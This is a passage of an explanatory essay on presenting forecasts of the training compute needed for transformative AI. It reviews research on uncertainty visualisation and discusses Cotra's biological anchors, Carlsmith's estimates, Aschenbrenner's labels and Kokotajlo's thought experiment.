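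The evidence that animated draws improve accuracy comes mostly from questions that compare quantities. Hullman and colleagues showed people error bars, violin plots (density curves mirrored to form a solid shape) or animated draws, with 96 people for each display. They asked how often one of two quantities would exceed the other. The correct answer was about 75%, but more than half of the people who saw error bars gave answers around 50 percentage points too low. People who saw the animation were much more accurate on questions about two or three quantities. On most questions about a single quantity, accuracy was about the same for all three displays.

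Required compute is a single quantity, so the animation probably won't help people read its probabilities. The animation might help when the chart also shows the amount of compute that developers could afford, which is uncertain too.

Viewers also have to watch the animation for a while to see unlikely outcomes. The experiment showed a new draw every 0.4 seconds, so someone who watches for ten seconds sees 25 draws. About 5% of the probability lies below Grok 4's physical compute, but the chance that none of the 25 draws falls there is more than a quarter. A viewer who stops watching without seeing one could conclude that such a low requirement was impossible. The animation therefore needs a static chart beside it, which also helps readers who print the page.

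### Smooth curves and overlaid curves

A smooth curve looks like a summary of measurements, because statisticians draw the same bell from thousands of measured heights. Readers can't tell from the line that this one comes from two numbers somebody chose. Dots may make the problem worse, since "3 dots out of 20" sounds like 3 attempts out of 20. That reading is nearly right for buses, which arrive repeatedly. Hullman, in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone*, distinguishes such frequencies from degrees of belief and notes that researchers have trouble even defining a correct answer when they ask people for subjective probabilities. A caption such as "each dot is 5% of one forecaster's belief" at least shows readers what they are counting.

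Some readers don't realise that a chart shows uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* calls this the deterministic construal error and gives the example of hurricane maps on which a widening cone shows where the storm might go. People who saw the cone wrongly inferred that the damage would increase over time. The paper adds that few studies can detect such errors, because researchers usually tell participants in advance that the picture shows uncertainty. A reader could similarly mistake a cumulative curve over FLOP for a record of growing compute. A title phrased as a question, such as "How likely is it that this much compute would be enough?", should make this mistake less likely.

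Overlaid curves can also mislead readers about how likely each hypothesis is. A forecaster who mixes several hypotheses, as Cotra did, may want to show them all on one plot. If each curve shows the distribution assuming its hypothesis is true, every curve encloses the same area, however unlikely the forecaster thinks the hypothesis is. Suppose one hypothesis has 5% of the weight and a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, and another has 30% of the weight and a standard deviation of 4 OOMs. The first curve peaks at 20% per OOM and the second at 10%, so the first hypothesis looks twice as important even though it has a sixth of the weight.

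Multiplying each curve by its weight fixes this. The peaks become 1% and 3% per OOM, and all the weighted curves add up to the forecaster's overall distribution. Separate panels with the weights in their titles show what each hypothesis implies on its own more clearly than an overlay does.

### Drawing the leftover probability

If the worked example had a leftover probability of 10% (the chance that no amount of compute would be enough), its density curve should enclose an area of 90%. The peak would drop from 8% to 7.2% per OOM, which readers could easily miss. Worse, plotting programs often rescale a curve to enclose 100%, which removes the leftover probability from the chart.

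The cumulative curve shows the leftover share better because it levels off at 90%, leaving a visible gap at the top. But a cumulative curve also leaves a gap whenever the chart ends before the curve reaches 100%. Even with no leftover share, the worked example has reached only 97.7% at 10^45. The gap therefore needs a label to distinguish "never" from "more than this chart shows", such as a bracket beside it reading "10%: no amount would be enough".

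A density chart can show the leftover share as a separate bar to the right of the axis, after a clear break so that readers don't mistake it for a very large number of FLOP. The bar's area should use the same scale as the area under the curve. A bar two OOMs wide would have to be 5% high, a little over two thirds of the peak's height, which makes the share hard to overlook.

This is even easier with dots. If the leftover share is 10%, two of the twenty dots move off the scale and into a new row labelled "No amount would be enough". In the table above, one dot would come from each of the two tallest stacks, leaving 3, 9 and 15 dots below 10^30, 10^35 and 10^40.

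If there is a 10% probability that no amount of compute would be enough, the 80% interval has no upper end, so an interval bar can't show that 10% as a length. An accurate chart would instead use an arrow pointing right from the 10th percentile, now 10^28.9, towards a box containing the 10%. In an animation, one frame in ten would show no line, only the words "no amount would be enough".

### Doubt about the model, beside the chart

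None of these charts can show how much to trust the method behind the probabilities. A forecaster who doubts the method can either widen the curve or state the doubt in words next to the chart.

In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) tested this with a story about alpacas in Peru. Ninety online workers saw 20-dot plots of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to send blankets. Blankets cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000, so sending them saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Later in the experiment, a line of text under each plot gave the forecasters' confidence in the forecast as high, medium or low. According to the instructions, confidence could be low because the scientists hadn't forecast for that remote area before and lacked some of the information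 they needed.

The lower the stated confidence, the warmer the forecast at which people still sent blankets. Without a confidence rating, they took more risk than the payoffs justified, and with a low rating they were more cautious than necessary. Everyone saw the plots without ratings first, so practice may explain part of that difference. The comparison between high, medium and low confidence is more reliable because those plots came in random order.

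Responses varied a lot around the average, and about half of the participants changed their threshold by less than 1°F between no rating and a low one. A second experiment, with another 90 people, also varied the spread of the dots. The spread affected their decisions more than the rating did. Depending on the spread, between 32% and 41% of people took more risk when the rating was low. Their trust in the forecast, however, followed the verbal rating and hardly depended on the spread. Padilla and colleagues recommend giving a verbal statement of confidence alongside the chart whenever possible.

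*Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that labels such as "high" or "low" uncertainty drew attention to information that people might otherwise have missed. But some people gave the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values. People did better with numerical ranges when the question was about a specific outcome.

A bare "low confidence" would be less useful on a compute chart than on a temperature chart. With the alpacas, doubt was an obvious reason to send the blankets. Doubt about a compute forecast could mean that transformative AI needs far less compute than the chart suggests or far more, and a reader might take it as a reason to prepare sooner or to ignore the subject. The note should therefore give the reason for the doubt and, if the forecaster thinks the error is more likely to be in one direction, state which.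 It should also state whether the curve already allows for that doubt. If the forecaster has already widened the curve, as Cotra did, a reader who sees "low confidence" beside it could discount the forecast twice.

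## Bands tied to reference points

To make an anchored band, the forecaster names a range of compute after a reference point and gives that range a probability. This is meant to give readers a sense of how much compute a figure like 10^35 FLOP is. A chart can show that the worked example centres on that figure without conveying its size.

The forecaster chooses reference points and divides the scale into named bands with boundaries near those points. Every possible requirement must fall into exactly one band. A band's probability is the difference between the cumulative curve's heights at its two boundaries. In the worked example, 10^31 lies 0.8 standard deviations below the mean and 10^27 lies 1.6 below it. The curve's heights there are 21.2% and 5.5%, so the band between them gets 15.7%. Any leftover probability needs its own row.

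| Required training FLOP (2020 algorithms) | Name of the band | Probability | With 10% left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^27 | Up to 3,300 times GPT-3 | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| 10^27 to 10^31 | 3,300 to 33 million times GPT-3 | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| 10^31 to 10^35 | 33 million to 330 billion times GPT-3 | 28.8% | 25.9% |
| 10^35 to 10^39 | More than that, up to a hundredth of animal evolution | 28.8% | 25.9% |
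| 10^39 to 10^43 | Within a factor of 100 of animal evolution | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Above 10^43 | Over 100 times animal evolution | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| No amount would be enough | | 0% | 10% |

Adding the rows from the top down to a given amount of compute gives the chance that this amount would be enough. In the third column, that chance is 21% for 10^31 and 50% for 10^35. Whole percentages are precise enough for inputs this rough.

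The bands also obscure how probability is distributed within them. Each of the middle four spans a factor of 10,000, the lowest has no lower bound, and the highest has no upper bound. About a fifth of the lowest band's probability is below the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which was not transformative. A forecaster could give that band a lower bound and move the probability below it to higher amounts of compute.

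GPT-3 is a convenient reference point because it dates from 2020, the same year as the algorithms in the worked example. Grok 4 would be confusing because its physical compute falls in the lowest band, but its effective compute measured against 2020 algorithms, about 10^29 FLOP, falls in the second. Anyone who names a band after a recent AI system first has to convert its compute to effective compute on the same 2020 basis.

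### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra built her distribution from six anchors, each of which compares training an AI system with something else. The anchors also serve as reference points on the compute scale.

| Anchor | What it compares AI training to | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain growing up over 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
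| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No value | 10% |

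The lifetime anchor starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs over 32 years. Cotra centred her distribution three orders of magnitude higher, at 10^27, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She did so partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3 had processed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then ruled out amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 10^28.

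Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying three rough numbers. She assumed 10^21 creatures alive at any time, about 10^4 FLOP/s for each (similar to a nematode, a small worm), and 10^16 seconds of evolution. The product is 10^41 FLOP.

The three horizon anchors are harder to picture. They all assume a model that does about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in a second. They differ in the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must go through before training can tell whether it did well. Cotra's formula is

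training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons.

She estimated the number of horizons from how data requirements grow with a model's parameters. For the medium horizon, nine hours is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, so a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP implies about 10^14 horizons. Making the horizon a thousand times longer raises the total at least a thousandfold, which is why the three medians are so far apart.

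The genome anchor assumes a model that matches the brain's rate of computation but has only about 750 million parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of the training would need long horizons.

The most vivid anchors in this set, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution, together have only 15% of the weight. The horizon anchors have 65%, but newcomers need a paragraph of explanation to understand them. Readers who remember only the vivid anchors will remember two unlikely hypotheses whose medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart.

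### Why an anchor is not a band

Each of Cotra's anchors has its own probability distribution, and these distributions overlap. A band is only a label for a range of compute. If transformative AI turned out to take 10^33 FLOP, that amount would fall only in the third band of the worked example. It would not show which of Cotra's anchors was right, because 10^33 FLOP is plausible under the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses.

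For the same reason, an anchor's weight is different from the probability of the region around it. Cotra put 10% on the evolution hypothesis, but this is not the chance that the requirement lies near 10^41, because her distribution for that hypothesis extends down to much smaller amounts and part of the long-horizon distribution lies at 10^41 and above.

A hypothesis can also centre on a value far from the reference quantity it is named after. A human lifetime of brain activity is 10^24 FLOP, but the lifetime hypothesis centres on 10^28. A chart that marks "human lifetime, 5%" at 10^24 would lead readers to infer a 5% chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough, which is much higher than the probability Cotra gives.

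Her own combined chart has a related problem, because it includes a seventh curve, to the right of evolution, for the 10% chance that none of the anchors is large enough. She explains that the curve's location is arbitrary and that she added it only to stop her plotting software from rescaling the others. A reader who misses the explanation will take the curve as a forecast of a specific, enormous amount of compute. A row labelled "more than evolution", with no value attached, avoids this.

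### Carlsmith's thresholds

A forecaster can also attach probabilities to single points instead of bands. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the FLOP/s needed to do what the brain does. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are two points on a cumulative curve, but he gave only a bound on the probability at each, so they don't determine the probability that the requirement falls between them.

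Carlsmith's wording distinguishes "enough" from "required". One workable method is sufficient to show that an amount of compute is enough, but showing that it is required means ruling out every method that uses less. He notes that this asymmetry applies throughout his report. It also applies to training compute, and naming a band "what the brain needs" obscures it.

The main chart compares his estimates with reference points from existing computers, whose speeds are known far better than the brain's. These include a chip of about 10^14 FLOP/s that cost around $10,000 and a Japanese supercomputer of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s that cost around $1 billion.

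Carlsmith's thresholds are for the compute needed to run a system, so they don't translate directly to a scale of training compute. His example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. He warns that even if his best guesses are right, AI as capable as the brain would not necessarily arrive soon.

### Aschenbrenner's school grades

A chart in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, labels effective compute with stages of schooling. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, the labels are roughly a preschooler for GPT-2, an elementary schooler for GPT-3 and a smart high-schooler for GPT-4. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of a talk he gave that year, summarizes his argument that compute and algorithms were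 each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He therefore expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

These labels are much easier to grasp than "medium horizon", and they spread quickly. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay in *The New Atlantis*, brought them to general readers, along with the expectation that five more orders of magnitude would produce models that outperform people with doctorates.

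But the grades carry no probabilities, so a reader learns which one comes next without learning how likely it is to need three OOMs or ten. The distances between grades are also uncertain. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized, Part 1*, Aschenbrenner credited what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason in steps or use tools, with about two OOMs, and admitted that the error bars were very wide.

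School grades also describe what a system can do, while the axis measures the compute used to train it. A required-compute distribution expresses uncertainty about how capability depends on compute, and printing grades at fixed points along the axis makes that relationship look settled. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats the high-schooler label as the argument's first leap of faith, since everything after it builds on that baseline. The label also assumes that a machine's abilities grow together, as a child's do. GPT-4 could write complicated code that few high-schoolers could. Yet high-schoolers manage projects that last a term, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, describes AI systems as only just approaching tasks that take a person a day.

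The date he named is still ahead. If it passes without such a system, that won't show where on the chart the label belongs.

### How position and categories affect judgment

Health communicators have long used something similar called a risk ladder, which lists levels of a hazard in order of size beside more familiar risks. An early US government guide to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, compared the risks of different concentrations with those of smoking and chest X-rays. Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller found in *High Risk or Low* (1994) that people judged the same risk to be more threatening when it appeared higher on the ladder.

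If something similar happens with compute, the ends of the scale will affect how large a requirement looks. The worked example's median is 60% of the way along an axis from 10^20 to 10^45, but 38% of the way along one from 10^20 to 10^60, where it could look modest. The comparison with radon is loose, because a radon reading is a measurement of the reader's own house, while a FLOP requirement is a guess about a system that hasn't been built.

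Cutting the scale into bands can also change the probabilities people give. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities lean towards an even split over the categories they see. They call this partition dependence, and suggest that people start by treating all the categories as equally likely and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

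Suppose someone believes there is a 21% chance that the requirement is below 10^31, but starts from an even split across the bands and adjusts only halfway towards that belief. Two of the worked example's six bands lie below 10^31, so this person starts at 33% and answers 27%. If the forecaster merges the four upper bands into one, the same person with the same belief starts at 67% and answers 44%. The halfway adjustment is invented, but it shows why a forecaster who collects other people's probabilities should try more than one set of bands.

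Cotra's categories could have affected her own weights in this way. An even split over her seven rows would give the three horizon anchors a total of 43%. If she had grouped them as one hypothesis about brain-sized networks, an even split over the resulting five rows would have given that hypothesis 20%.

However, she assigned probabilities to the seven categories in stages. She first put the chance that evolution's amount of compute or less would be enough at 90%, and then the chance for the long-horizon amount or less at 80%, although she could see how someone might put the second figure at a third. After weighing the four hypotheses that require less compute, she gave the long-horizon and evolution anchors what remained. Working in this order makes the estimates depend less on the number of categories, though yes-or-no questions may also pull estimates towards 50%.

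Reference points can also influence readers through anchoring. In an experiment from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

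Seeing 10^41 before forming a view might pull a reader's estimate towards it in the same way. Moving the exponent even a tenth of the way from 35 to 41 quadruples the compute. Naming reference points at both ends might offset this effect, but I know of no experiment that has tested this with FLOP.

### What readers take a label to mean

Cotra wrote that she would count a hypothesis as having worked out if any training run used an amount of computation well within its range, even if the run did not resemble her description of the hypothesis. Her anchors are therefore closer to bands than their names suggest. A reader who sees "evolution, 10%" may conclude that there is a 10% chance that somebody will create AI by simulating evolution. A label such as "about as much computation as evolution used" would discourage this misreading.

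Another mistake is to treat an anchor as a limit. Cotra put at least 15% of her probability above 10^41, the median of her evolution hypothesis. That includes half of the hypothesis's own probability and the 10% she gave to "none of these", which lies above the hypothesis altogether. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reasonably describe evolution's computation as a soft upper bound on what people should need, but Cotra didn't use it that way when she assigned probabilities. A human lifetime isn't a lower limit either, since the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient.

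The reference points are also much less exact than they look. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the estimate for a human lifetime is therefore 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a range as wide as one band in the worked example.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Carlsmith imagines applying one of the usual methods for brains to a computer chip that nobody understands. Counting one operation per transistor per clock cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a chip that actually performs about 10^14, an estimate 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether counting synapses in a brain leads to the same kind of error. Carlsmith also found that people who discuss the brain's FLOP/s rarely define the term, and that the possible definitions lead to different numbers.

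Ahuja and Schmidt's review contains an example of false precision. They built on an estimate by Ege Erdil, who divided the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun by the theoretical minimum energy for a computation and got 10^45 FLOP. Using the efficiency of the human brain instead of that minimum gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using that of the whole human body gives 2 × 10^40. Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that readers who accept this approach replace Cotra's 10^41 with "1.79E40 FLOP".

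Three significant figures are far too many for this quantity, and "about 10^41" or "about 10^40" would be just as informative. The same review lists a critic's estimate of 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, so the result depends mainly on what one thinks has to be simulated. The revision also hardly changes the forecast. It moves one hypothesis by about three quarters of an OOM, and that hypothesis has only 10% of the weight, so the weighted average exponent across the six hypotheses changes by less than 0.1.

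### Do biological anchors say anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects all biological reference points. He argued in 2021 that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much a given level of knowledge requires, and he thinks that alone ruins the forecast. He also argues that brains and evolution use computation so differently from anything engineers will build that their totals don't help.

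Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and predicted strong AI for around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, ahead of Moravec's date, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky expected AI well before Cotra's date for other reasons. He gave few numbers, although *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, mentions that he once offered, not entirely seriously, to bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030.

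In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, concedes that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He says her framework leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, whereas climate models try to include every major influence on the temperature and so can aim at a best guess.

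He still thinks it is useful for setting limits. Once somebody can afford an extremely expensive method that would probably work, AI should arrive by that method or by a cheaper one that people find first. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50% and said he could sympathise with anyone between 25% and 75%. He gave at least a 10% chance by 2036 and found anything above 50% hard to defend. He drew the opposite lesson from Moravec's 1988 prediction. If AI arrives within a few decades of 2010, he thinks the prediction was impressive given how little information Moravec had.

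This reply depends on the compute-heavy method working, and Yudkowsky had already disputed that assumption. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably work, given enough compute and a few decades of further research.

The evidence up to 2026 favours Karnofsky on that point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that scaling has mostly continued to work and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect has appeared. But Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with correctly arguing that AI would come sooner than 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would replace it. Most of Karnofsky's limits still hold because they are looser than a forecast. The weakest is his ceiling of 50% for 2036, because Alexander puts current opinion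 anywhere from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Much of the shift towards earlier dates comes from errors in the assumed growth rates, which are little evidence for or against the anchors.

Alexander goes further and tries to rule out the short-horizon anchor. He reasons that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so transformative AI would already exist if that were enough. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the amount of experience that passes before training gives feedback, while the measurements he relies on show how long a task the finished system can complete. Cotra allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to long ones. If they do, success at hour-long tasks would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Grok 4's effective compute, about 10^29 FLOP, is also still roughly a hundred times smaller than that anchor's median.

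No evidence so far shows that the compute requirement lies near any of the anchors, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on its being near one. A forecaster who accepts his reading should attach cumulative probabilities to the reference points, such as Cotra's 80% probability that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough. Giving 29% to the band from 10^31 to 10^35 is a claim about where the requirement lies, and needs stronger support.

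## Comparisons and thought experiments that give a sense of scale

Many adults misjudge numbers far smaller than 10^35. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin asked American adults to place large numbers on a line running, for example, from a thousand to a billion. If that line is a metre long, a million belongs one millimetre from the left end. About half the participants spaced the numbers correctly, but nearly all the others put a million roughly halfway along, as though "thousand", "million" and "billion" were evenly spaced. Those who made this mistake also tended to be more optimistic about largely ineffective policies in invented political scenarios.

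Exponents probably invite the same mistake, although Landy and colleagues tested number words and not powers of ten.

Comparisons with familiar things help people understand numbers in the news. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) reports three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 people in total. The researchers added short explanations to figures from news articles, for instance that 300 million firearms is about one for every person in the United States. The explanations made people substantially better at remembering figures, estimating ones they had not read and noticing ones the researchers had altered. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents software that restates physical measurements, such as weights and volumes, in terms of familiar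 objects. People found articles with these restatements more helpful, and the restatements improved their estimates of new measurements.

A comparison like "one for every person" works because dividing by a familiar quantity leaves a small number. No familiar quantity is close enough to 10^35 to do this. If all eight billion people alive had done one sum per second since the Big Bang, they would have done about 3.5 × 10^27 sums, and they would have to repeat this 29 million times to reach 10^35. Forecasters therefore compare training compute with money, machines and brains, and each comparison depends on a conversion that the reader doesn't see.

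### Money, chips and electricity

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky estimated that one very demanding training run would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. The model would be ten times the size of a human brain, and each attempt at its task would take days, weeks or months of intensive thinking.

Converting dollars to FLOP here depends on an unstated price of compute. At AlphaStar's price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a million trillion dollars would buy 10^35 FLOP, which is also the median in the worked example.

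That price is out of date. In 2025, an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for very roughly $2 an hour. If it sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 40% of its rated speed, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. The last two rows of the table also account for improving algorithms, one at Cotra's assumed pace and the other at Epoch AI's.

| Assumptions | Cost of a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
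|---|---|
| AlphaStar's price, 2020 algorithms | $1,000,000 trillion |
| 2025 rental price, 2020 algorithms | $140,000 trillion |
| 2025 rental price, six years of algorithmic progress at 30% a year | $29,000 trillion |
| 2025 rental price, six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year | $190 trillion |

The last figure is less than two years of the world's economic output. It is less than 1/5,000 of the first, although the forecaster's view of the requirement has not changed. Most of the drop comes from algorithmic progress, whose rate is disputed, so a forecaster who quotes a cost needs to state which year's prices and which year's algorithms it assumes.

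These sums also assume that somebody could buy any amount of compute at the going rate, which is impossible because the largest amounts would require too many chips. Performing 10^35 FLOP in a year would take about eight trillion H100s, nearly a thousand for every person alive. Grok 4's estimated compute would occupy about 40,000 H100s for a year. Chip counts are easier to picture than a million trillion dollars, but they depend on the chip model, its utilisation and the length of the run, and they become outdated when faster chips are released.

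Converting chips to electricity requires another assumption. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling and networking, those eight trillion chips would use about 2,400 times as much electricity as the world generated in 2022. Two readers of Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), an essay about what people could do with 10^35 FLOP, instead used the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. One got 10,000 times the yearly electricity production of the United States. The other tried to use the same assumption, a million erased bits per FLOP, and got 18.7 times. The second calculation is correct on that assumption, but the number of erased bits is a guess, and the result is proportional to it.

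### Animal brains and earlier models

Karnofsky also compared AI models with animal brains, writing in 2021 that large models before 2020 were roughly the size of a honeybee's brain and that GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse's. Models would have to grow by another factor of 100 to 1,000 to come within range of a human brain.

People use different measures to compare AI models with brains. Karnofsky bases his sizes on Carlsmith's estimates of how much computation brains do. Kokotajlo instead counts connections, and finds that AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses.

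Neither measure gives the compute needed for training. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses assume models of the same size, but their median estimates of training compute are seven orders of magnitude apart.

Readers may also assume that a model compared to an animal has that animal's abilities. GPT-3 could write essays, which a mouse can't, but it presumably couldn't have controlled a mouse's body. Karnofsky describes its ability better when he says it resembled a person who puts no more than a second of thought into each word. He also cites Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern who looked for the most impressive things honeybees do and concluded that AI systems could probably do them. This is a useful check on the comparison, but it provides little evidence about whether the match continues up to humans.

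Comparing the requirement with the compute used to train earlier AI models avoids biological assumptions and at least compares like with like. However, the ratio depends heavily on the choice of model and how compute is counted. The worked example's median is 330 billion times GPT-3's training compute and 200 million times Grok 4's physical training compute. It is only about 800,000 times Grok 4's effective compute, if algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020. All three ratios are correct, so a writer can make the requirement sound distant or close by choosing among them.

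### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, asked readers to imagine what people could build with 10^35 FLOP, and then to say how likely it is that this much compute would be enough to train transformative AI.

In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Over the next five years, DeepMind and OpenAI use 10^35 FLOP on the projects that actually took about 10^23. Ordinary academic projects use 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^20, and students have a trillion times more compute on their laptops. Kokotajlo suggests that readers take five minutes to think of their own projects before he describes five.

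| Project | What people would build | How they would spend the compute |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | A game-playing system like AlphaStar, enlarged to the size of a human brain | Up to 10^30 FLOP on each of 30,000 games, then text, images and video |
| Amp(GPT-7) | A language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies divide tasks among themselves | Training the model, then selecting the best of 50,000 such organisations over 50,000 generations |
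| Crystal Nights | A virtual world in which creatures evolve intelligence | One millionth of Cotra's estimate for real evolution, with shortcuts to make up the difference |
| Skunkworks | Software that designs and tests machines | Simulations a million times more detailed, for 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations |
| Neuromorph | A simulated brain, adjusted until it learns | 100,000 simulated brains, each running for a year, over 100,000 generations |

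Some of these have modest precedents. For Skunkworks, Kokotajlo cites antennas that an evolutionary search designed for a NASA spacecraft. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair a contractor had designed conventionally. The shortcuts in Crystal Nights include starting with large-brained land animals, reducing the resources needed to maintain big brains, and rewarding creatures for solving puzzles instead of reproducing.

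The budgets are rough, and the details of Amp(GPT-7) look more exact than they are. Kokotajlo calculated its selection stage at 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, using six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A commenter pointed out that running a model takes only two of those six FLOP, since the other four are for training, and that Kokotajlo had counted only one token for each call to the model. If a call took 1,000 tokens, the corrected total would be 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the budget. The plan could be scaled down to fit the budget.

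Kokotajlo then estimates a 90% chance that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020 in this imagined world. He says his own reasoning would give 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's judgment.

### From one answer to a curve

The answer gives one point on the cumulative curve, the probability that the required compute is at most 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Kokotajlo puts this probability at 90%. He estimates that Cotra puts it at about 50%, based on measuring her chart with a ruler, and would be surprised if the true figure was outside 45% to 55%. Someone unfamiliar with logarithmic axes can disagree with either of them by giving a different percentage.

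The two questions don't match exactly, because in the thought experiment the whole field has five years to do research with vastly better computers. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, commented that so much compute would help people search for better learning algorithms. If they found one, transformative AI might arrive in the imagined world even if 2020 algorithms would have needed more than 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo meant the question to be about 2020's ideas, so a forecaster who borrows it should say whether new algorithms count.

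A single point also doesn't determine the rest of the curve. In the worked example, the curve's height at 10^35 FLOP is 50%, and many changes to the curve would raise that to 90%. The table shows three, each with the resulting chance that six extra OOMs, for a total of 10^29 FLOP, would be enough.

| Version of the worked example | Chance that 10^35 is enough | Chance that 10^29 is enough | Median |
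|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 12% | 10^35 |
| Narrow bell curve centred on 10^33 | 90% | 0.5% | 10^33 |
| Everything below 10^35 scaled up in proportion | 90% | 21% | 10^32.1 |
| Whole curve moved to the left | 90% | 53% | 10^28.6 |

None of the three is very attractive. The narrow curve puts 80% of the probability within four OOMs, which would require far more knowledge than anyone has. Moving the whole curve puts about 15% of the probability below the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Scaling in proportion makes the density drop ninefold at exactly 10^35. Kokotajlo used this method in a footnote to estimate how much earlier the median date would be if the answer were 80%, but called the sharp drop "obviously silly".

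Developers won't have 12 extra orders of magnitude of physical compute any time soon, so a reader who wants to know about the next decade cares more about six. Several reviewers of the essay argued that its scenarios give almost no evidence about whether six would be enough. They said that showing how to do a job with a trillion dollars is no reason to think a million would be enough.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy. Suppose you think a new bridge might need anywhere from a hundred to a billion tons of steel, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000. You would rule out the highest amounts and spread their probability over all the lower ones, including a hundred tons. He thinks readers who accept that 12 OOMs is probably enough should adjust their distribution over compute in the same way.

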